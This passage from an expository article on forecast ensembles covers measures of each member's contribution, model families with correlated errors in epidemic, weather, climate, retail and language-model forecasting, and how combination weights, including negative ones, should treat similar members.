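A positive value means that the member improves the ensemble. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used this measure for people who forecast current events, averaging each person's contribution over the events that person forecast. They chose it because people's forecasts tend to be highly correlated, so nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others, and ordinary scores do little to tell people apart. On this measure, someone who is right when most of the crowd is wrong makes a large contribution.

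Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, worked out what determines the contribution when the ensemble is a plain mean and the score is squared error. For member i of n members, with errors written as e, it is:

Contribution of i = −eᵢ²/n² − (2/n²) Σ eᵢeⱼ + [(2n − 1)/(n²(n − 1)²)] × (Σ eⱼ² + 2 Σ eⱼeₖ)

The sums cover the other members, and the last sum counts each pair once. A member contributes more if its error is small, if the others' errors are large, if its errors have the opposite sign to theirs, and if the others' errors share a sign. The sign comparisons use products of raw errors, so unlike Pearson correlations they include shared bias.

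Here are the four parts for the invented example of weekly deaths, averaged over the four weeks:

| Part of the contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own squared error | −11 | −56 | −11 |
| Others' squared errors | 83 | 28 | 83 |
| Products of own errors with others' | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Products among the others' errors | −28 | −28 | 28 |
| Total | 44 | −56 | 144 |

A and C are equally accurate, but C contributes over three times as much. This is because removing C leaves A and B, whose errors move together, while removing A leaves B and C, whose errors partly offset each other.

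Members of a probabilistic ensemble can also complement each other in how uncertain they are. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters were overconfident, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. The ensemble averaged quantiles, and all the forecasts had the correct centre, so the ensemble's standard deviation was the mean of the members'. A third forecaster contributed the most when its standard deviation was between 0.7 and about 2.4. At 1.8, its own forecast was much too wide, but it brought the ensemble's standard deviation to the correct value of 1. A measure of distance between point forecasts would have shown no difference between the three, because their centres were the same.

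Leave-one-out can undervalue members that have close substitutes. If an ensemble contains only A and C, whose average is perfect, adding an exact copy of A raises the squared error from 0 to 11. Removing either A or its copy brings the error back to 0, so each contributes −11. But a hub that removed both because of these scores would be left with C alone and a squared error of 100.

### Averaging over all subsets

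Kim and colleagues' second method measures what a member adds to every possible smaller ensemble. It adapts the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its players. For a score where lower is better:

Contribution of i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / ((n − 1)!(n − 1))] × (score of S − score of S with i added)

The sum covers every non-empty subset S of the other members, and s is the number of members in S. The weights average the improvement over all subsets of the same size, and then average those averages over the sizes. The original Shapley value also includes the empty subset. Kim and colleagues leave it out because an ensemble with no members makes no forecast to score, so they describe their measure as an informal approximation.

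In the invented example, adding A to B alone lowers the squared error by 300, and adding it to C alone lowers it by 100, for an average of 200. Adding A to B and C together lowers it by 44. Averaging 200 and 44 gives A a contribution of 122, compared with −53 for B and 197 for C. With two copies of A alongside C, each copy has a positive contribution of about 19, because the calculation includes the case where one copy joins C alone.

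Giving credit to substitutes can also reward copying. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games in which a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. They prove that a player can increase its total Shapley value by entering a copy of itself. In these games, leave-one-out would give both copies zero. The proof doesn't carry over directly to an averaged ensemble, where a copy changes the forecast by giving the original more weight. In the example with A and C, copying A would reduce its total contribution from 100 to 39.

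### What the Hub's models contributed

Kim and colleagues first applied leave-one-out to nine models that had forecast deaths in Massachusetts four weeks ahead throughout 2021. The more accurate models generally contributed more. In the week ending 25 December, however, the model with the least accurate forecast, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, contributed the most. Its WIS was 123.4, against 20.4 for Karlen-pypm, but it was the only model whose forecast was too high, so including it moved the ensemble's median up towards the outcome.

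This case shows that an inaccurate forecast can be the most valuable one, but the researchers picked this single week to illustrate the point. Nobody could have known when the forecasts were made that the other eight would be too low. If they had been too high, the same forecast would have made the ensemble worse.

A larger comparison covered ten models that had submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts of deaths for the 50 states. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead and covered 109 weeks, from November 2020 to November 2022. The ensemble was an equally weighted mean of the models' quantiles.

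| Model | WIS | Average over subsets | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
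| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

More accurate models mostly contribute more. The two most accurate models contribute the most by either measure, and the least accurate one does the most harm. Five of the ten have a negative leave-one-out score, so removing any one of them would have improved the ensemble. Three of those five have a positive average score over subsets, because they would have helped many smaller ensembles. PSI-DRAFT is the only model whose leave-one-out score is higher than its subset average, presumably because a poor forecast does less damage when nine others dilute it.

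Karlen-pypm contributes more than BPagano-RtDriven despite a slightly worse WIS, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it added something accuracy doesn't capture. But the accuracy ranking depends on how they scored missing forecasts. Karlen-pypm was missing 6.4% of its forecasts, and in each of those cases they gave it the worst score that any model received. BPagano-RtDriven had none missing. When they ignored missing forecasts instead, Karlen-pypm had a WIS of 33.1 and was both the most accurate model and the largest contributor. It also ranked first on both measures when they filled the gaps with average scores.

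The comparison between USC-SI_kJalpha and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID is better evidence, because USC-SI_kJalpha was clearly less accurate but had the higher leave-one-out score under all three treatments of missing forecasts. The number of harmful models is less certain, since only three had negative leave-one-out scores when the researchers ignored missing forecasts or gave them average scores.

### Noise, cost and missing forecasts

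Marginal contributions largely avoid the shared-outcome trap. In the example with a true probability of 0.5, adding the second forecaster lowers the expected squared error by 0.005, and the unpredictable part of 0.25 cancels out because it is the same in both scores. The random outcomes still make the estimate noisy. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it would take about 800 questions to reduce the standard error to half the gain. Aitchison and colleagues used only 113 questions to measure the "replaceability" of language models, a version of leave-one-out that chooses the best remaining team each time.

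A few difficult forecasts can also dominate the average. In the Massachusetts data, the variance of the nine models' leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.03 for one week in July 2021 to 387 for one week in August. In that August week, the models' contributions to small subsets varied especially widely, which can make the subset average unstable. Removing one or two other models changed the leave-one-out scores little.

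For n members, leave-one-out requires n + 1 ensembles per forecast, while averaging over subsets requires all 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty ensembles. That is 1,023 for ten members and about 268 million for 28. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) describes a package for the statistical language R that calculates both measures. In the paper's tests, the subset method took over 20 minutes with more than 12 models, even for five forecasts.

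Kim and colleagues released the package in July 2026. By default, it gives every subset the same weight, whereas the earlier study gave every subset size the same total weight. With ten members, subsets of four or five make up about half of the total weight under the package's default, but only 22% under the earlier scheme. Users can choose either scheme.

The package can ignore a model's missing forecasts, or fill each gap with the worst or the average of the other models' contributions in that case. Its documentation shows how much this choice can matter, using flu hospitalization forecasts from three models. The researchers deleted one of the four forecasts by one model, PSI-DICE. Its average leave-one-out contribution is 37 if users ignore the gap, 28 if they fill it with the average, and −18 if they fill it with the worst. The other two models' contributions were unusually large in the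 week of the deleted forecast, at 182 and −182, so filling the gap with the worst value outweighed the three forecasts that PSI-DICE did make.

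## Why do a few model families make up most ensembles?

Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the similar errors in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to how forecasters build and choose models. Teams use a small set of methods and the same surveillance data, and both the teams and the Hub reward the accuracy of individual models. As evidence that the errors are similar, Dudley and Eisenberg cite clusters of correlated errors among the Hub's case models.

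Dudley and Eisenberg grouped the models by their errors and did not check whether the models in a cluster shared methods or data, so the clusters can't be used to test the explanation.

### What clusters of errors can reveal

Even a perfect clustering of errors might not reveal which models are related. In 2020, Remmers and colleagues built a set of hydrological models from interchangeable modules, so they knew which models shared code. They then tried to infer the relationships from the models' output alone but could not recover the full family tree, according to *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022).

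Researchers also disagree about what makes two models dependent. Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion (2021), in *From Many to One*, list definitions based on the distance between outputs, common descent, shared components, correlated errors or statistical dependence. Two models can be dependent under one of these definitions but not under another.

The Hub's error correlations suggest that it has one large family of models and a few outsiders, not several families of similar size. Errors had an average correlation of 0.60 overall and 0.82 within three clusters. If the clusters were of equal size, about a third of all pairs of models would lie within a cluster, and this would fit the averages only if the correlation between clusters averaged about 0.49. But Dudley and Eisenberg describe the correlations between clusters as much weaker or negative. For these to average 0.1, about 70% of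 pairs would have to lie within a cluster, which would put roughly four-fifths of the models in the largest one. These calculations assume that both reported figures are averages over pairs, and they are rough because some pairs never overlapped for long enough to count.

### Shared data

Most of the Hub's models used the same surveillance counts, and only a few groups added data on mobility, wastewater or internet searches. When a holiday delays reporting, a model that simulates transmission and one that extrapolates the trend start from the same low count.

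Artificial intelligence (AI) weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, depend even more heavily on one source. Nearly all of them train at least partly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), according to Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*. ERA5 combines more than ten million observations a day with a physical forecasting model, which fills in what the observations leave out. Any bias in the physical model can enter ERA5 and spread to every AI model trained on it.

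Gupta and colleagues compared forecasts from seven AI models with measurements from 458 weather stations in India. The models' average errors in temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Errors in ERA5 account for only part of this gap, since a station measures one point while a model forecasts the average over a grid cell. But when researchers use ERA5 as the truth, they can't detect any error that all the models share with it.

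Comparisons with ERA5 may therefore understate how alike the models' errors are. Suppose errors measured against ERA5 have a correlation of 0.5, and switching to station data adds the same error to every model, independent of their existing errors, which makes each model's typical error 30% larger. Each model's error variance then rises by 69%, and because the models share all of that increase, the correlation rises to 0.70.

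Training data also affects individual models. Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on sixteen datasets, came closest to ECMWF's operational forecasts, while most of the others came closest to ERA5.

Models that share data can still produce different forecasts. The seven models started from the same ERA5 conditions on 15 July 2022, but their temperature forecasts for the next day differed by several degrees in parts of India. Yet all of them were too cold over the Indo-Gangetic Plain and too warm over the Western Ghats. Gupta and colleagues measured these errors against ERA5, so a bias in ERA5 can't explain them. One day is too little to tell whether the pattern was a lasting bias or the result of unexpected weather.

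In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different architectures from 30 starting dates across the four seasons. About 50% of the error variance was common to the models one day ahead, and about 60% five days ahead. Garg and colleagues argue that the training data, the training procedure and the score that a model learns to minimise now matter more than its architecture. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because all the runs also started from ERA5. Any error in the starting conditions was therefore common to all ten models, and such errors grow as the forecast gets longer.

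Many models are also trained to minimise the same score, squared error. Under this score, the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could take either of two paths, a model therefore scores best by forecasting a weak, blurred storm across both. Garg and colleagues found this loss of fine detail in every architecture trained to minimise squared error. They also cite an experiment in which Subich and colleagues changed only the training score of the GraphCast model, and the smallest features it represented realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km. Different architectures may therefore offer little diversity in errors if they all learn from the same data and minimise the same score.

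### Shared code and the cost of a new model

Climate scientists have traced model families through shared code. Their main source of ensembles is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects simulations from modelling centres around the world. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, clustered models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall they simulated. Models were strongly alike if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component or were successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the next generation had strong ties to their predecessors and that some shared code with other models. They argued that users of the ensembles largely overlooked these connections.

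Kuma and colleagues used documentation instead of model output to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They focused on the atmosphere code. They defined a family by its oldest ancestor and found 14 families, or 12 main ones in the version published in 2023. The counts of model runs below come from their *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy'* (2022), where a run is a version of a model with its own configuration or resolution.

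| Family | CMIP3 | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCM (US Community Climate Model) | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| ECMWF | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| HadAM (UK Hadley Centre) | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| UCLA GCM | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| All others | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 24 | 65 | 103 |
| Share of the three largest families | 50% | 52% | 69% |
| Effective number of members, if relatives err identically | 8.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 |

The effective number in the last row is one divided by the sum of the families' squared shares. This formula assumes that all runs in a family make the same error, that different families' errors are independent, and that all errors have the same variance. Under these assumptions, the effective number fell by over a third between CMIP3 and CMIP6, even though the ensemble more than quadrupled in size, because most of the additions came from families that were already large.

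Even in these figures, CCM and ECMWF count as separate families, although both descend from an early ECMWF model and split in the 1980s. Kuma and colleagues separated them because each had since become large and varied. Together, they supply 57% of the CMIP6 runs.

Related models do not always make identical errors, though. Common ancestry makes similar results more likely, but how much more likely depends on the family. Kuma and colleagues compared the models' climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. All six HadAM models in their CMIP6 comparison were more sensitive than average, but the CCM and ECMWF models were spread widely on both sides of the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research institute, explains that modellers must tune a shared component to work with the rest of their own model, and that this tuning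 can change the component's behaviour substantially.

The largest families are also those whose code is easiest to obtain. CCM's descendants have public source code, and ECMWF licenses its model widely within Europe. Models with private code, such as those of the Canadian and Russian centres, have few or no descendants elsewhere. Kuma and colleagues note that the code that spreads most widely this way may not be the best, since other centres can't build on a good model they can't use.

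Starting from an existing model also saves a lot of work. A climate model has components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and a team that wants to improve one component needs all the others to run it. New Zealand's scientists, for example, wanted to reduce errors over the Southern Ocean, and they adapted the British model instead of writing their own. Such decisions are sensible for each team, but the adapted model adds far fewer new assumptions to the ensemble than an independently written model would.

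Models would still share some errors if teams wrote more of their code from scratch. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) point out in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* that all climate models rest on the same limited knowledge of the Earth and face similar technological limits. Independent teams may all leave out a process that no one understands well.

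### Selection for accuracy

Modellers usually tune each model to minimise its own error, and forecast hubs often weight each member by its own error. Dudley and Eisenberg argue that this favours models that resemble each other. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible.

Suppose a hub has five unbiased models and can include only three in its ensemble. Three of the models belong to one family, with an error variance of 100 each and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. The other two have an error variance of 110, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 with each other and with those of the family. If the hub picks the top three models on an accuracy leaderboard, it gets the whole family, and their average has an error variance of 93. Averaging one family member with the other two models would give an error variance of 64.

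The same ranking influences which models people build next. A new team can see that the family holds the top three places and will probably start from its method. The leaderboard doesn't show that a fourth model from that family would add almost nothing to the ensemble.

### The success of one method

In retail forecasting, one successful method has spread widely. In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, reports that more than 5,500 teams took part and that the top 50 entries all used ensembles of decision trees. Most used LightGBM, a program that builds trees one after another, each reducing the error left by the previous ones. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that many winners of two other contests, on grocery sales and restaurant visits, also used LightGBM.

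Contestants had good reason to choose LightGBM. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) reports that the winning M5 entries beat the organisers' best benchmark by more than 20%. The overall winner used only this family, averaging LightGBM models that forecast each future day directly with others that used each day's forecast to predict the next. An ensemble can win a contest with a single family if that family is much more accurate than the others.

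In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (October 2026), Iyer and Dabbeeru tested whether that lead still holds. They compared LightGBM with several newer kinds of model, some of them pretrained on large collections of other time series. The data came from four retailers and included the M5 data. The closest rival was their own "world model", a neural network that keeps a description of each product's state and updates it each period based on the planned prices and promotions.

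LightGBM did better on fast-selling and heavily promoted products, and the world model did better on products with a short history. A plain average of the two forecasts had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of data set and level of detail, which ranged from single products in single stores to a whole chain. In 240 paired tests on individual items, the average was clearly more accurate than LightGBM in 106 and clearly less accurate in 18.

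So years after LightGBM dominated the M5 leaderboard, a second family could still improve on it. Six of the nine data sets came from one retailer, though, which limits the result. On the final periods, which were held back from all tuning, the average was the most accurate forecast for only three of eight data sets, but it was never the least accurate. Leaving out the world model would have made an ensemble less accurate, even though a team choosing one model for a contest might reasonably have ignored it.

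### Incentives to agree and to stand out

Forecasters can also make their forecasts more or less alike on purpose. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed the incentives to do either in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006).

In one of their models, forecasters want clients to believe that they are well informed. Each forecaster has a private estimate and knows the public consensus. Clients infer the private estimate from the forecast and later judge how close that estimate came to the outcome. The forecaster expects the outcome to fall between the private estimate and the consensus, and so moves the forecast towards the consensus to make the private estimate seem closer to it than it was. If clients expect this, it stops working, and forecasts become less precise instead of biased towards the consensus.

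The incentive reverses in a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Someone who forecasts the consensus has many close rivals if the consensus is right. A forecaster who stands apart is less likely to be accurate but faces fewer rivals, so exaggerating one's private information can improve the chance of winning. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer showed in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) that the average of these exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than the average of honest ones.

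In an invented example, public information puts an outcome at 100, with a variance of 100. Each of ten forecasters also has a private estimate, whose error has a variance of 100 and is independent of everyone else's. An honest forecaster gives equal weight to the public figure and the private estimate.

| Weight on the private estimate | Expected squared error of one forecaster | Error correlation | Expected squared error of the average of ten |
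|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (herding) | 58 | 0.84 | 49.9 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 50 | 0.50 | 27.5 |
| 0.7 (exaggerating) | 58 | 0.16 | 13.9 |

Herding and exaggerating make each forecaster worse by the same amount, but herding nearly doubles the error of the average while exaggerating halves it. This is because honest forecasters all give weight to the same public figure. Doing so makes each forecast more accurate, but averaging cancels the errors in their private estimates and leaves the error in the public figure. For the average of ten, the best weight on the private estimates would be about 0.91. A weight of 1.5 exaggerates too much and would give the average an expected squared error of 47.5, much worse than with honest forecasts.

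These theories concern what forecasters report, not which method they use. M5's contestants competed for the top places, yet almost all the leaders chose the same kind of model. Presumably, giving up the best available method would have hurt their chances more than standing out would have helped.

In 2024, Manish Raghavan analysed a game in which players choose a method and benefit from being both accurate and different from their rivals. A player may do better by using a different language model from its competitors, or by adding randomness to its answers, than by using the most accurate model. Only a different model can give an ensemble new information, because added randomness is just noise that averaging removes.

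### What predicts shared errors in language models

Large language models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, which would limit the diversity they add to an ensemble. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It used answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

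When two models both got a question wrong on Hugging Face, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. Some pairs agreed far more often. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Someone building an ensemble by company name would have counted them as independent.

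A regression then estimated how a pair's traits predicted its rate of agreement. The last row of the table is the sum of three of the regression's coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement when both are wrong | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added if both come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | Not available |
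| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

Models that share a company or architecture, or are similar in size, tend to agree more often in their errors. On Helm, though, accuracy matters about six times as much as sharing a company, so two accurate models from different companies are likely to agree in their errors more often than two average models from the same company.

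In a third data set, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of human readers. More accurate models again had more correlated errors, but the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from chance. Human ratings of résumés are subjective, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the reader.

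These results suggest that choosing models for accuracy can make their errors less diverse, even when the models come from different companies. The results are for multiple-choice questions and ratings, not forecasts. The correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports on forecasting questions also reflects outcomes that no model could have foreseen.

### Converging on the right answer

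Good models may also resemble each other because they are all accurate. Kuma and colleagues note that climate models can produce similar output because they share code or because they have all moved closer to reality, and they don't think every model should be as unusual as possible. Knutti and colleagues found that the CMIP5 models agreed better with observations than earlier generations did, and that the poorest models had disappeared. Such progress normally makes predictions somewhat less diverse.

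Better models can have more highly correlated errors even if they share no mistakes. Suppose two models each have an error variance of 100, with 60 from events nobody could foresee and 40 from the model's own independent mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 60/100, or 0.60, the same as the Hub's average. If both teams halve the variance from their mistakes, and the mistakes remain independent, the correlation rises to 60/80, or 0.75. The errors are now more correlated, even though both models and the average of their forecasts have become more accurate.

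The answer key to a multiple-choice test can be wrong, and two models that both find the true answer will then appear to share a mistake. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and a model finds the true answer to all of them, those questions make up a twentieth of its apparent errors if it scores 60%, and a fifth if it scores 90%. More accurate models would therefore appear to share a larger proportion of their mistakes. This could account for part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found, although they did not estimate how much.

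Convergence on the truth can't explain all the similarities between models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed more when they shared a company or architecture, even after allowing for accuracy.

The retail comparison is a more direct example of an avoidable error in a dominant method. Iyer and Dabbeeru withheld some existing products from training and had the models forecast those products from their recent sales. In the worst case, LightGBM forecast only two-thirds of actual sales, while the world model was always within 11%. LightGBM had learned to rely on product labels, and it had never seen the labels of the withheld products. Refitting it without the labels reduced its largest increase in scaled error from 0.311 to 0.061.

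## How should weights treat members that resemble each other?

If every member of an ensemble gets the same weight, the largest family gets the most influence. In a plain average of the CMIP6 climate model runs, for example, two related families account for 57% of the weight. Unequal weights could correct this. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to calculate the weights that minimise the combined forecast's error variance, given each member's accuracy and the correlation between members' errors. In practice, these weights often do worse than equal ones, because forecasters have to estimate the accuracies and correlations from a short history.

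### The best weights for two members

Suppose two unbiased members have error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and an error correlation of ρ. The second member gets a weight of w and the first gets 1 − w, so that the weights sum to one and the combination stays unbiased. Its error variance is:

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

At the minimum, the slope of this expression with respect to w is zero. Solving for w gives:

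w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here are the results when the first member has a standard deviation of 1 and the second, weaker member has one of 1.5.

| Error correlation ρ | Best weight for the weaker member | Variance with the best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
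| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 | −1.06 | 0.55 | 1.53 |

The better member alone has a variance of 1. Adding a weaker member lowers the variance when the correlation between their errors is low, but this improvement shrinks to zero as the correlation rises to 2/3. Above 2/3, adding the weaker member lowers the variance again, but only with a negative weight.

The combination equals the better forecast plus w times the gap between the two forecasts, so the best w depends on how the gap relates to the better member's error. Below a correlation of 2/3, the better forecast tends to be too low when the weaker one is above it, so moving towards the weaker one helps. At 2/3, the gap does not help predict the error, as would be the case if the weaker member were a copy of the better one with independent noise added. Above 2/3, the better forecast tends to be too high when the weaker one is above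 it, so moving away from the weaker one helps.

The less accurate member's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Two equally accurate members get equal weights, however similar they are.

### More than two members

Newbold and Granger extended the formula to any number of members in 1974:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

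Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with the members' error variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, and **1** is a column of ones. With these weights, every member's error has the same covariance with the combination's error. If one member had a lower covariance than the others, giving it more weight would further reduce the combination's error variance. Members of a large family usually get small weights because the combination already contains much of their shared error.

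Equal weights are optimal if every row of Σ has the same sum, as Elliott and Liao (2025) note in *Combining Forecasts*. This can happen even when an ensemble has distinct families. In the earlier example, 12 equally accurate members form three families of four, with a correlation of 0.9 within families and 0.2 between them. Every row has the same sum, so no other weights could beat the plain mean. Unequal weights are better only if the families differ in size, accuracy or how closely their members' errors are correlated.

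### Should weights be negative?

Most forecasters rule out negative weights or set them to zero. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines whether this is wise and finds that negative weights arise when members' errors are highly correlated, which usually means the forecasts are too high or too low together.

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose the better member forecasts 110 and the weaker one 120. The best combination is 110 − 0.24 × 10, or about 107.6, which is below both forecasts. If the correlation were 1, the weaker member's error would always be 1.5 times the better member's, and the best weights would be 3 for the better member and −2 for the weaker one. If the outcome were 100 and the better member forecast 110 and the weaker one 115, the combination would be 3 × 110 − 2 × 115 = 100.

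Outcomes often fall outside the range of the forecasts. Radchenko and colleagues looked at the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. Growth was outside the range of all the one-year-ahead forecasts in 83% of periods, inflation in 43% and unemployment in 37%. In those periods, no average with positive weights could have been exactly right.

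The case against negative weights is that they are unstable. Suppose two members have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and an error correlation of 0.95. The best weights are 1.375 and −0.375, which give a variance of 0.98, 9% lower than the 1.08 from equal weights. If a small change in accuracy then makes the members swap standard deviations, the old weights give a variance of 1.35, 26% higher than equal weights.

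A floor of zero on the weights limits such losses. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that the floor has the same effect as lowering the variances and covariances of members that would otherwise get negative weights. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the floor is equivalent to reducing the covariance from 1.2 to 1.0 and the weaker member's variance from 2.25 to 1.85. The reduction helps if the original estimates were too high, which is more likely for members that looked bad enough to get a negative weight.

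Zero is an arbitrary floor for weights, though. Radchenko and colleagues simulated two forecasts and estimated their weights from 30 observations. In one case, the best weight for one forecast was −0.29. A floor of zero removed nearly all the random variation in the estimated weight but left it 0.29 too high on average, and the combination did worse than with no floor. A floor of −0.26 did best. With only two members, 30 observations were enough for a negative weight to improve the combination.

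### The forecast combination puzzle

Estimation error is the usual explanation for the forecast combination puzzle, in which equal weights beat estimated "optimal" ones. For an ensemble of 28 members, the formula for optimal weights uses 28 error variances and 378 covariances. A year of weekly forecasts provides only 52 outcomes from which to estimate these 406 numbers.

Smith and Wallis made this argument in 2009. If the best weights are close to equal, they showed, estimating them can add more error than the weights remove, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, then worked out the theory by treating the estimated weights as random. In the simplest case, with two members and an estimated weight that is independent of their forecasts, the added error variance is:

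Variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

The weights of similar members are hard to estimate because their past forecasts differ so little. Errors in those weights have little effect, though, because moving weight between two similar forecasts barely changes the combination. If the covariances are stable, the two effects roughly cancel, so similarity doesn't increase the variance added by estimating the weights, even though the weights look erratic. That added variance is about the variance of the best combination divided by the number of past occasions.

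Estimating the weights adds more error as the number of members grows. According to Elliott and Liao, with m members and T past occasions, the expected squared error exceeds the best combination's by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. By this rule, 28 members and 52 weeks of data would raise the squared error by 52%. The rule underestimates the increase when m is this close to T. For normally distributed errors, the squared error would more than double.

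Estimating the weights also adds more error when the outcome is harder to predict, which is why equal weights did better in Elliott's simulation when the common shock was large. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2, the best weights reduce the variance by 0.15 relative to equal weights. Estimating them adds about 0.82/T, so they beat equal weights after about six occasions. If both members' errors also include the same unpredictable shock with a variance of 9, estimation adds 9.82/T, and the estimated weights beat equal weights only after about 67 occasions.

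Elliott and Liao argue that the possible gains from unequal weights are usually small in practice. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with more than 40 quarters of growth forecasts in common. Equal weights did better than estimated ones on new data in about half of the groups. Many groups shared forecasters, so this is much weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be. They also drew random error correlations for seven equally accurate members. With 100 past occasions, errors in estimating the weights lost more accuracy than unequal weighting could gain in nearly all cases, and with 200 they still did in 90%.

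But random correlations rarely produce large families. Elliott and Liao searched for the worst case for equal weights and found that it was an ensemble with many near-copies. They simulated eight equally accurate members in two arrangements. In one, two members made independent errors, while the other six were almost identical and added nothing to the first two. In the other, seven members made independent errors and only one was redundant. They estimated the weights from 100 past occasions. Every forecast contained an unpredictable error with a variance of 1.

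| Weights | Squared error with six near-copies | Squared error with one redundant member |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.500 | 1.143 |
| Estimated by the Bates–Granger method | 1.614 | 1.230 |
| Equal | 1.735 | 1.156 |
| Based on each member's own past accuracy | 1.735 | 1.158 |

Estimated weights beat equal weights when there are six near-copies but do worse when there is only one redundant member. Weights based on each member's own accuracy don't help in either case. The copies are as accurate as the other members, so these weights can't reduce the influence of a large family. Bates and Granger suggested such weights, inversely proportional to past squared error, to avoid estimating correlations. Wang and colleagues report that in large comparisons these weights did better than weights that used the correlations.

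Elliott and Liao consider the worst case unlikely because a forecaster could ignore near-identical forecasts. It is more plausible in an ensemble of opportunity with one large family, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub seems to be, although members of real families differ more than the simulated copies do.

Some researchers dispute that estimating the weights is the main problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Zischke and co-authors showed in 2022 that, with enough data, the variability in a combination's performance comes entirely from fitting the individual models, not from estimating the weights. This is compatible with a penalty of (m − 1)/T for estimating the weights, which also vanishes as T grows. Ensembles with dozens of members and a few years of data are far from that limit.

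### Evidence from euro-area forecasters

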